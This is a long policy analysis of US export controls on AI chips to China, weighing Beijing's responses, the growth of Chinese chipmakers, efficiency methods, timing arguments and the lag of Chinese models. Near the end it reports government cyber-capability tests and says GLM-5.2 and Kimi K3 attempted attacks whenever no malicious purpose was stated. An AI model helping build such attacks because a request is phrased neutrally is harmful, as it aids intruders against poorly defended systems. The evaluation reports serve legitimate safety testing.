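American policy may have caused Beijing's refusal of the chips Washington now allows. Chinese companies bought Nvidia's chips for years, and Beijing did not try to stop them while Nvidia held 95 per cent of the market. It discouraged purchases to this extent only after Washington had banned the best chips, offered weaker ones, blocked those and then allowed them again. Tech Policy Press' *The Rise and Fall of Nvidia’s Geopolitical Strategy* also blames Lutnick's remarks and the proposals to track chips.

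China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so distrust of American suppliers is only part of the explanation. It set up a national investment fund for semiconductors in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan, published a year later, aimed to replace many imported chips. Companies still bought Nvidia's products under those policies. American restrictions probably made this long-term goal urgent and gave officials who wanted to limit imports an answer to companies that complained.

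In *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, the leading AI researcher Andrew Ng (2025) gave a different explanation for the ban of September 2025. He thought that American restrictions had pushed China to improve its chips, and that its willingness to cut off Nvidia was "a strong sign of its faith in its domestic capabilities". But ten months later Beijing was letting companies apply for H200s. A Shanghai export-control lawyer told the South China Morning Post that Chinese chips were unlikely to meet the country's needs in the near term. Beijing seems to have been willing to accept a chip shortage that its own industry could not yet end.

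If American restrictions did create much of the distrust, that is a stronger argument against having imposed them than for selling chips now. Lifting the ban on the H200 did not restore the attitudes Chinese officials held in 2021. Several years of steady supply might reassure them, but Washington would also have to convince them that it would not later cut off the supply to put pressure on China. The more they believed this, the less leverage the United States would gain from China's dependence.

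## Do export controls speed up China's own chip industry?

Critics say the export controls have backfired by speeding up the industry Washington wanted to slow. Kumar (2025), in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*, blames the controls for a wave of investment in Chinese chips and argues that clever software lets Chinese developers manage with fewer chips. Villasenor predicted in his Brookings article that a shortage of American chips would widen Huawei's market and so lead it to invest more.

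Export controls may free Chinese chipmakers from their strongest competitor, lead the Chinese government to spend more on those chipmakers, and push AI developers towards methods that need fewer chips. China's chip industry would have grown without the controls too, so the question in each case is how much the controls added.

### The record before October 2022

China had been trying to replace foreign chips for eight years when the controls began. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* estimates public spending on this effort since 2014 at about $150 billion, nearly three times the $52.7 billion in the US CHIPS Act of 2022. The Made in China 2025 plan called for Chinese factories to supply 70 per cent of the chips used in the country by the end of 2025, but they supplied about 30 per cent.

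A lack of willing customers held China's chip industry back more than a lack of money. Officials had pressed companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, but foreign chips were usually better. Up to 2021, Chinese toolmakers had only 10 to 15 per cent of China's market for chipmaking equipment. In 2020, according to Smith and Burack, Beijing tried to force companies to adopt Chinese chips, and Xi told government and industry to pursue "import substitution".

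Some of Beijing's urgency in 2020 was a response to earlier American restrictions. Washington cut off the telecommunications company ZTE from American parts for a few months in 2018 and restricted Huawei from 2019. But Han, Jiang and Mei found that China's dependence on US technology peaked around 2009, well before those restrictions, and has declined since.

### A market without Nvidia

Chinese customers became more willing to buy Chinese products after 2022. Chinese toolmakers' share of the home market rose from 25 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025, above the official target of 30 per cent. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its own Zhenwu 810E chips, which it compares to Nvidia's H20. At least nine Chinese companies have shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 AI chips each.

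Chinese chip suppliers now have customers who once avoided them, and can plan their next products around those customers' needs. CSIS credits the export controls with much of this change, and Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* also cites the fear of another cut-off.

Cambricon's revenue gives some idea of how much a Chinese chipmaker gains from a protected market. It stayed at about 700 million yuan a year from 2021 to 2023, while Nvidia was still selling its cut-down chips in China. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it reached 3.5 billion yuan ($530 million), according to Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026). However, the surge began in late 2024, when Nvidia could still sell the H20 in China, so the loss of a competitor cannot fully explain it.

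The worldwide AI boom, rather than export controls, could explain Cambricon's growth. Cambricon was sheltered from competition with Nvidia, and its third-quarter revenue was 104 per cent higher than a year earlier. Nvidia's revenue rose by 103 per cent in almost the same period, with hardly any sales in China. Cambricon might have grown faster if SMIC had supplied it with more wafers.

Extra revenue speeds up an industry only if companies invest it. Li (2026), in *AI芯片需求持续释放，寒武纪Q3营收同比增长104.47%，净利润增147.74%*, reports that Cambricon's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 rose 4.9 billion yuan from the same period of 2025, while its research spending rose only about 0.4 billion. Inventories grew by 6.7 billion yuan to 11.7 billion, more than the company's sales in those nine months. Cambricon's orders are helping its suppliers expand if most of this stock is wafers and memory for future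 chips. But if much of it is finished chips, demand is weaker than the sales figures suggest.

CXMT has grown faster, but its growth owes less to the controls. The memory maker's revenue reached 118.7 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, seven times as much as a year earlier. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, links the industry's strong results to tighter American controls. But CXMT's chief executive, Cao Kanyu, attributed his company's results to new capacity and to high prices during a memory shortage that began in 2025. Memory makers in other countries have gained from those prices too.

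Chinese companies don't necessarily gain the sales that American companies lose. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, models a complete halt to US semiconductor sales to China. It estimates that American companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year, while companies in mainland China would gain only $9 billion, less than those in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan or Japan. The model covers all semiconductors, but Chinese companies would probably win a larger share of lost AI chip sales, because American rules also restrict many advanced chips from other countries.

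Beijing could have protected its chipmakers without the controls. In 2024 it reportedly told telecommunications companies to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027, and it now limits imports of the H200. But while its internet companies could buy Nvidia's best chips, Beijing did not make them give up Nvidia, presumably because that would have put them far behind their American competitors. Washington put them at that disadvantage by restricting sales of the best chips. Of the three parts of the backfire claim, the controls probably made the most difference to this one.

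### State money

China's national chip fund has raised money three times: about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The second round was 47 per cent larger than the first. At the same growth rate, the third would have raised about 300 billion yuan. By this crude measure, the 2022 and 2023 controls added at most 44 billion yuan, or about an eighth of the third round. The estimate leaves out provincial and private money, and the second round may have been larger because of the American action against ZTE.

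Smith and Burack also find it hard to believe that more Nvidia sales would lead Xi to slow a campaign on which he has staked so much. The size of the first two funding rounds supports their view. But before 2022, much of the money went into chips and tools that Chinese companies were reluctant to use, so the controls may have made the same subsidies more effective.

There is some evidence that American restrictions lead to extra subsidies for Chinese companies. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* examined publicly traded Chinese manufacturers on the US Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence to receive American technology. It reports that their research intensity, normally research spending as a share of sales, rose by 17 per cent in the year after they were listed, partly because they received more government subsidies. The effect was stronger in state-owned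 companies.

Direct grants matter little to Cambricon now. It received about 123 million yuan from the government in the first nine months of 2026, compared with a net profit of 3.7 billion yuan. It benefits more from government pressure on other companies to buy Chinese chips, and from electricity subsidies that make those chips cheaper to run.

Private investors have also moved towards companies that replace foreign technology. TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that such companies make up about 60 per cent of those going public in 2026, up from 41 per cent in 2022. The controls may have encouraged this, but Chinese regulators also favour these companies when approving listings, and the proportion was already high in 2022, the year the controls began.

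### Chips and the machines that make them

Controls on chips increase demand for Chinese chips, but controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many of them Chinese factories can make. The United States has had both since October 2022, and their combined effect differs from that of either one alone.

In an invented example, Chinese customers want 100 units of compute a year, and Chinese factories can make 60 with foreign equipment or 20 without it. When Nvidia can sell freely, customers buy only 10 units from Chinese chipmakers because Nvidia's chips are better.

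| Nvidia's chips | Foreign equipment | Chinese chips sold | Imports | China's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On sale | On sale | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Banned | On sale | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| On sale | Banned | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Banned | Banned | 20 | 0 | 20 |

A ban on chips alone multiplies Chinese chipmakers' sales by six. If Washington also bans chipmaking equipment, their sales only double, and China has a fifth of the compute it wants. A ban on equipment alone makes no difference in the first year, because Chinese factories can already make more chips than they sell, but it stops them from expanding later. Ben Thompson of Stratechery favours this policy of allowing chip sales while banning equipment. It keeps Chinese chipmakers small but gives China all the compute it will pay for.

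When factories cannot expand quickly, a protected market raises prices more than output. Cambricon kept 40 per cent of its third-quarter revenue as net profit, which suggests customers had few alternatives. The company can spend that profit on engineers, memory and Chinese tools, but it cannot help SMIC buy ASML's best machines.

The equipment controls have had a measurable effect. *Investigating the Effect of the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on China*, from the South Korean research institute KIEP, found that China's imports of chipmaking equipment fell by 32.5 per cent. The fall was particularly large in regions with advanced factories and foreign owners such as Samsung and SK Hynix, so foreign chipmakers accounted for part of it. CSIS judges that the controls have held Chinese factories at roughly the 7-nanometre generation of chips. It also cites a 9.8 per cent fall in China's chip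 output in 2022, but the controls began only that October, so most of that fall must have had other causes.

But the controls left gaps. KIEP found that Dutch equipment exports to China rose as South Korea's fell. Chinese companies bought roughly 230 of ASML's older "immersion" printing machines between 2023 and 2025, according to Gregory Allen, an analyst and former US official. SMIC makes AI chips with such machines, so the factories' limit in the example is above 20 units and well below 60.

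Equipment controls can also backfire, though more slowly, by giving Chinese toolmakers a protected home market. Chinese companies now supply 40 per cent of the Chinese market for etching tools and for thin-film deposition tools, which carry out two of the main steps in making a chip. One of these companies, Naura, reportedly supplies 60 per cent of the furnaces on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines. Many American toolmakers still sell more to China each year because its chip industry is expanding so fast, but they told CSIS that their sales would be growing much faster if Chinese chipmakers were not removing American tools from their factory designs.

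Most of these gains are in equipment for older kinds of chip. The hardest machine to replace is ASML's most advanced printer, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. A laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly built a prototype using parts from older machines and help from former ASML engineers. Reuters reported that the prototype might produce working chips between 2028 and 2030.

If Chinese tools let the factories in the example expand by 30 per cent a year, their output would grow from 20 units to 74 in five years. That is more than the 60 they could have made at the start with foreign equipment, though with that equipment they would presumably have expanded too. The equipment controls therefore delay Chinese production for years, even if they eventually create strong Chinese toolmakers.

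### What happened under earlier restrictions

The most careful evidence that export controls encourage innovation comes from a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. The US government had planned to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18 before the rule took effect. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported goods in the 59 restricted categories with companies that had imported goods only in the 18 dropped categories, using data on about 10,000 importers up to 2013.

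Imports of restricted products from all countries fell by 55 per cent relative to the comparison group, so the companies could not simply buy elsewhere. They spent 49 per cent more on research and applied for 41 per cent more patents. Granted patents also rose, which makes it less likely that the companies were only filing more applications. But their sales fell by 3.4 per cent, and the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant when the researchers matched companies more closely.

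Chinese suppliers of the restricted products responded even more strongly. Their patent applications in the restricted technologies rose by 361 per cent, from a very low base of about one a year for every fifty suppliers to about one for every eleven. The researchers identified the suppliers from 2014 tax records, seven years after the rule, so some companies may be in the sample because they had innovated and won customers in the meantime. This would exaggerate the effect.

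Companies that the US government restricts by name have fared worse. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), compared 182 Chinese companies on the Entity List with similar companies that were not on it. The restricted companies' patents fell by 9.9 per cent, or by 14 per cent after adjusting for how often later patents cited them. Companies that had worked with American inventors accounted for the entire fall. Patents rose modestly in the fields that supply technology to the restricted fields, which fits the finding about suppliers after 2007.

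In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) studied company accounts from 2012 to 2024 instead of patents. They work for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They found that being on the Entity List cut revenue by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and assets by 36 per cent, although the companies generally survived. Only 149 of about 1,200 restricted Chinese companies had published enough data to include. The researchers also could not see whether a company had moved business to a new company outside the list. Huawei, for example, sold its Honor phone brand in 2020 so that Honor could keep buying American parts.

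With losses this large, a company can put a larger share of its revenue into research and still spend less on it. If revenue falls by 58 per cent and the research share rises by 17 per cent, research spending falls by about half. This only illustrates the effect, because the two figures come from different sets of companies.

Studies of whole industries suggest similar harms. Han and colleagues found that in sectors where American and Chinese technology have moved further apart, Chinese companies produce more patents but their profitability, productivity and market value fall. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American applicants filed 12 to 40 per cent fewer patents in China in restricted fields than in others. This could mean that less American technology reaches China, but it could also help Chinese companies, because an American inventor with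 no Chinese patent cannot stop them from using the invention in China.

Customers also seem to matter more for innovation than restrictions do. *The Impact of the Trade War* (2024) found that American tariffs on Chinese goods reduced Chinese companies' research spending, apparently because they expected to sell less in the United States, while sanctions had no significant effect in the years it covered. Unlike those tariffs, chip controls give Huawei more customers.

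A much older case suggests that the benefits of temporary protection can last. Liu and colleagues cite Réka Juhász's study of the Napoleonic Wars, when a blockade kept British cotton yarn out of parts of France. French spinners in those regions adopted mechanised spinning, and the industry kept its advantage there long after the wars. But French workshops could build spinning machines, whereas SMIC depends on chip-printing machines that no Chinese company can yet supply.

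China's own export limits led to a similar response elsewhere. After Beijing cut its rare-earth export quotas in 2010, other countries developed new sources and their manufacturers innovated more, according to research that Liu and colleagues cite. Yet when China restricted rare earths again in October 2025, the United States and its allies still depended on Chinese supply. Even when a cut-off spurs innovation, replacing the supplier can take more than fifteen years.

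For AI chips, these studies suggest that export controls help companies that make substitutes, such as Cambricon, and hurt companies that need the restricted chips, such as DeepSeek and ByteDance. Huawei is in both groups, because it wins customers from Nvidia but the Entity List has cut it off from TSMC's factories. None of the studies measures how many good AI chips Chinese factories can produce, which matters most here. A company can file many patents and still lack the machines to make what the patents describe.

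### Doing more with fewer chips

Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, an open model from November 2024, was an early sign of how far developers could get with a restricted chip. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) found from the model's published code and documentation that Tencent had trained it on H20s. The model is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its weights for each word fragment. Tencent also stored many numbers in a compact 16-bit format, which can make training up to 2.5 times as fast on suitable chips, and used software that divides a large model among many chips.

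Gupta and colleagues concluded that better software was making chip limits futile, but most of that software came from outside China. Google published the number format in 2019, and the program that divided the model is Microsoft's DeepSpeed. American university laboratories use the same methods because they cannot afford enough chips either. Tencent also had a good supply of H20s, so its model is poor evidence of what a developer could do without American chips.

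DeepSeek trained its V3 model on the H800, a chip Nvidia made for China with slower links to other chips. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each word fragment. The engineers divided the work so that chips exchanged less data, and scheduled the exchanges to happen while the chips were calculating. Slow links made this effort more worthwhile, so the controls probably prompted some of it. DeepSeek would have done much of the rest anyway to save money.

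Efficient methods also help developers who have more chips. Suppose American developers have 10 units of compute and Chinese developers have 1, and a new method doubles the work each chip can do. If only the Chinese use it, the effective ratio drops from 10 to 5. Once the Americans adopt it too, they have the equivalent of 20 units against 2, and the ratio is back at 10. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, so American companies can copy them quickly. The leading American developers publish much less, so their Chinese competitors have to work out more for themselves.

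The absolute amount of compute matters as well as the ratio. If a useful or dangerous model needs 1.5 units of compute, a developer with 1 unit cannot train it until the new method arrives. Greater efficiency may therefore let China reach a given capability sooner without narrowing its gap with the United States.

Kumar goes further and argues that advanced chips merely make AI cheaper, and that China can save money in other ways, such as on engineers and energy. If that were right, the controls would do little harm to China's AI, but a stronger Chinese chip industry would not help it much either. If the controls did speed up that industry, this would then be mainly a commercial problem for Nvidia.

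Some researchers also link the controls to China's many open models. A company that fears losing access to foreign technology has a reason to prefer a model it can download, adapt and run on its own computers. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for this preference by counting "forks", the copies programmers make of a software project to work on it. Around major American policy announcements, forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week among Chinese developers, or about one extra copy of each project every seven weeks, and by 0.012 among American developers.

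Jin and colleagues also found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers turned more towards compressing models, adapting them with less computing power and running them on small devices. They describe both findings as associations and do not claim that the controls caused them. Other events happened around the same time. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first controls, and DeepSeek released its R1 model a week after the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule.

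China was already promoting open-source software before the 2022 export controls. A 2015 government plan encouraged open collaboration, and the 2021 five-year plan made open source part of national digital policy. A shortage of chips may have added a commercial reason to release models openly, because a developer that cannot serve many users itself loses less by letting others run its model. But Meta had no such shortage when it began releasing the weights of its Llama models in 2023, mainly to attract developers and weaken its competitors' market position. Alibaba and DeepSeek would have had the same reasons even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips.

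## How the timing of AI progress changes the balance

A chip sold to China adds to the country's compute as soon as it starts running, but any benefit to the United States from Chinese dependence on Nvidia comes years later, if at all. Two analysts who agree about how many chips Huawei makes, how hard it is to switch from CUDA and what Beijing will allow may therefore still disagree about selling chips to China, because they differ on how much the next few years matter compared with the years after them.

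### Early costs and late gains

Suppose that a country loses 1 unit of advantage a year for five years by selling chips to a rival, because the sales give the rival more compute. After that, the selling country gains 2 units a year for another five years if the rival's developers still depend on its chips, but nothing if they have switched to their own country's chips. These figures are invented to illustrate the structure of the disagreement, and nobody has measured the real ones.

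If all ten years matter equally, the seller gives up 5 units for a chance to gain 10, so selling breaks even when dependence has a 50 per cent chance of holding. If the early years count double, the seller gives up the equivalent of 10 units for the same chance to gain 10. Selling then breaks even only if dependence is certain to hold, and otherwise leaves the seller worse off.

| Weight of each early year | Cost of selling | Gain if dependence holds | Chance of holding needed to break even |
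|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 25% |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 75% |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 3 | 15 | 10 | Cannot break even |

Counting the early years double has the same effect as assuming a 50% chance that the contest will be over within five years. If it is over by then, later gains are worth nothing, so the 10 units are worth only 5 on average, even if dependence is certain to hold.

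A government that expects the next five years to be decisive could wait and start selling in the sixth year. A 50% chance of lasting dependence would then again be enough to justify selling. But dependence would be less likely by then, because Chinese developers would have spent five more years writing software for Huawei's chips.

In a January 2026 article in Foreign Affairs, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman argued that chip policy should depend on whether AI accelerates towards superintelligence, meaning systems that far surpass people at every intellectual task, or levels off for a long time. If it accelerates, they would tighten export controls as far as officials can enforce them. The Brookings article *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) described their argument and claimed that progress had already levelled off, so the United States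 had little reason to give up the Chinese market. That claim was soon out of date, because less than two months later Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

Even with fast progress, the next few years will be decisive only if an early lead brings an advantage that the rival cannot cancel by catching up later.

### Time to prepare

Dwarkesh Patel conceded to Huang that China would probably outproduce everyone in the end, but said that there were "these few critical years" before then. The AI model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and browser. Because an American company had the model first, it could let other companies use it to repair their software before anyone else had a similar tool. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, reports that Firefox's developers, with access to the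 model, fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025.

If a Chinese developer had reached that level first, China's government could have exploited the flaws before anyone fixed them. Such an advantage can last even after a rival catches up, because software repairs remain in place and stolen secrets can't be taken back.

Compute also determines how widely a government can use such a model. Patel said that a million AI hackers would be much more dangerous than a thousand, though the gap between the two countries is smaller than in his example. Most estimates give the United States 7 to 12 times as much compute as China, so if Americans could run a million copies, China could run roughly 100,000. But chip sales that doubled China's compute would let it run twice as many copies, whichever country had trained such a model first.

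In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects to treating AI as trade policy aimed at spreading American technology abroad. He expects AI to become any nation's main source of military and economic power. He writes that a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. In a January 2026 essay that Lockwood quotes, he estimated that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successors unaided. If the leader could then pull steadily further ahead, the early years would count for much more than double.

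Amodei tied this outcome to chips in an earlier essay, quoted in ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025). If China could get millions of chips, he wrote, both countries would have very powerful AI, and China might take the lead by devoting more talent and money to military uses. If China could not, the United States would lead alone, "at least temporarily".

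Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it stands to gain from export controls, much as Nvidia does from chip sales. Amodei's comparison with swordsmen also depends on a far longer lag between the United States and China than anyone has measured.

Huang doubted that withholding chips would delay China's AI progress. He told Patel that Anthropic had trained Mythos Preview on a "fairly mundane" amount of ordinary computing capacity, which China has in abundance. China probably does have enough chips for one such training run, but developers also need compute for the experiments that come before it, and each Chinese company controls only part of the national total. Patel answered that his argument did not depend on a threshold, because any additional compute helps a developer train a better model or run more copies of it.

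Huang also argued that if the next few years are critical, they are the time to make sure that the world's AI models are built on American technology. Patel asked how that would stop a Chinese developer from launching cyberattacks, and Huang admitted that there was "no guarantee either way".

His reply is stronger if developers are also choosing their long-term platforms in these years, because sales made now would then bring larger gains later. In the example, if dependence brought 4 units a year instead of 2, a 50 per cent chance that it lasts would be enough, even with the early years counting double. But AI systems are making it easier to move code between chips, so a choice of platform made in 2026 is less likely to last until the 2030s.

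### How far behind are Chinese models?

The lead that gives defenders time to prepare has been a matter of months. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its capability index since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind. DeepSeek estimated a gap of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

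In June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Overall it was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Its cyber skills matched those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The difference between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview varied enormously with the test:

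| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced high-school mathematics | 97.8% | 95.0% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Fixing faults in real software | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Building attacks on browser software | 21.4% | 57.2% |

GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview both score near the maximum on mathematics and science tests, so those tests can no longer show how far apart the models are. CAISI wrote the program-rewriting test itself and has not published it, so developers could not have trained their models on the questions. GLM-5.2 scored about half as high as Mythos Preview on that test.

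This may help to explain the very different finding in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). A small percentage gap can be consistent with a lag of many months, and it is weak evidence of how the models compare on the most difficult work.

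For the argument about decisive years, cyber skills matter more than an overall score. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that British and American government testers ran in July on Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps needed to take over a simulated company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test of 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any program on the target. The best American models managed it for 20 of the flaws.

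Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one of its ten attempts, so Chinese models can already attack small, badly defended systems. A lag of four to eight months gives defenders time to fix a browser that updates itself, but it helps much less with old equipment in hospitals and power stations, which may stay in use for years.

### What explains the lag

Chinese executives mostly blame the chip shortage. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, who said in May 2025 that limited computing resources were the most severe problem and that tighter controls would widen the gap with the United States in AI use. Feith (2026), a former US official, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that compute would probably decide the contest.

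If compute alone determined progress, however, Chinese models would be much further behind. A country with a tenth of the leader's compute is 3.3 doublings behind. If both countries' compute doubled every six to ten months, as the compute needed for the largest models does, the trailing country would reach each new level 20 to 33 months after the leader. The measured lag of Chinese models is about a third of that or less.

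Some of the difference must come from good engineering and from methods that spread through published research. Anthropic emphasises smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. It accuses Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. It argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing these routes.

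Distillation makes chip controls less effective, because a developer that trains on the leading model's answers can stay close behind with far less compute of its own. Anthropic points out that such a developer still needs some compute. A developer that keeps a dangerous model private for a few months denies its competitors those answers, which gains it time regardless of chip exports.

If chip sales cut the compute ratio from 10 to 5, they would remove one of the 3.3 doublings that make up the gap. As a rough estimate, if the lag shrank in proportion, it would fall from seven months to about five. That is a modest change in a long contest, but it would cut defenders' preparation time by nearly a third. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the gap may be widening anyway, as American companies use AI to develop their next models.

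### Selling for volume and selling for dependence

Supporters of sales want both revenue and leverage from the Chinese market, and the two come at different times. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) offers a way to separate them. Ding and Dafoe count a good as strategic if it is important, private companies or individual armed services would neglect the wider national interest in it, and the resulting gains or losses fall on one country more than on its rivals. All three conditions must hold. Machine guns are important to an army, for example, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so governments need not give them special attention.

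Some goods are strategic because established producers are hard to catch. Aircraft engines cost so much to develop, and their makers learn so much from experience, that China's engine makers still lag despite state support. Ding and Dafoe call this the cumulative logic. A country with such an industry should try to maximise the industry's worldwide sales.

Other goods are strategic because a supplier can cut them off, which Ding and Dafoe call the dependency logic. Before the First World War, Winston Churchill had to decide whether to switch the British navy from coal to oil. Oil would make its ships faster and extend their range, but Britain had plenty of coal and would have to import oil from distant countries. Chinese companies face a similar choice between Nvidia's better chips and a safer domestic supply.

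A government may have to choose between maximizing its companies' chip sales and using the leverage those sales give it over a rival. Ding and Dafoe give the example of chipmaking equipment, for which American companies had about half the world market. Washington could use that position to deny China the machines, but European and Japanese competitors might then take the lost sales. To keep Nvidia's sales as high as possible, Washington would likewise have to refrain from using the leverage they create.

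The revenue arrives with each sale and offsets some of the early disadvantage of selling. If it were worth a quarter of a unit a year in the original example, selling would break even at a 37.5 per cent chance of lasting dependence instead of 50 per cent. But Nvidia already earns far more than it spends on research, so the actual offset is probably small. Leverage takes longer to build, and it is weaker for chips than for oil, because a navy burns oil and soon has to replace it.

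Ding and Dafoe, by contrast, think AI matters most because it can raise productivity throughout an economy, as railways and electricity did, and they expect its spread to take decades. Their view supports Huang's emphasis on applications and suggests giving the later years at least as much weight as the early ones. However, the country that runs the chips gets most of those benefits, so selling chips might also hurt the seller for more than five years. And a government can use an AI model for cyberattacks long before the rest of the economy has adapted to the technology.

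### How the rival responds

The Chinese government has more control than the rival in the example, which simply buys chips and either stays dependent or leaves. Mowshowitz expects it to block Nvidia's sales whenever they threaten Huawei, which would leave the United States with only the sales it should not want to make. China's rationing of the H200 fits that prediction. The government could allow chip imports during the years when compute matters most, then close the market before the United States gained anything from China's dependence.

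Restrictions also provoke responses, including smuggling, distillation and limits on rare-earth exports. A forecast that only subtracts the unsold chips from China's total will therefore overstate how much restrictions achieve.

A narrower gap could also change how the two governments treat each other. Anthropic fears that in a close race, companies would release models before testing them properly and governments would hesitate to regulate. It thinks AI safety talks with China would go best while the United States had a large lead. When Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk asked Amodei how export controls fitted with earlier warnings about racing, he said the two were not really opposed.

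The history of nuclear weapons offers some evidence against Anthropic's view. A country that is far behind may refuse any agreement that would keep it behind. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. The two countries signed their first agreement limiting strategic missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

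Cutting off a rival can also lead to war. Ding and Dafoe note that Japan bought about 80 per cent of its oil from the United States before the American embargo of 1941. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor about four months after the embargo began, partly because it planned to seize oil supplies in South-East Asia. The parallel with chips is loose, because chips are less urgent than oil in wartime and China has already lived with the controls for several years.

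Huang told Patel that treating China as an enemy was unlikely to make anyone safer. Mowshowitz supports the talks between researchers that Huang proposed, but doubts that a promise not to misuse AI would be enough, because nobody can check that China is keeping it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos from satellites, but satellite images cannot show what a model is doing inside a data centre. A promise from Beijing also would not bind a North Korean hacker who downloads a Chinese open model. In the government tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused when testers asked it to build an attack without stating a malicious purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks either.

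Even a small effect on the risk of war could outweigh everything else in the calculation. If the seller's country would lose 100 units of advantage in a serious conflict, a policy that raised the yearly chance of one by one percentage point would reduce its advantage by an average of 1 unit a year, as much as selling the chips does in the original example. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how chip sales affect that risk, or even of whether they raise or lower it.
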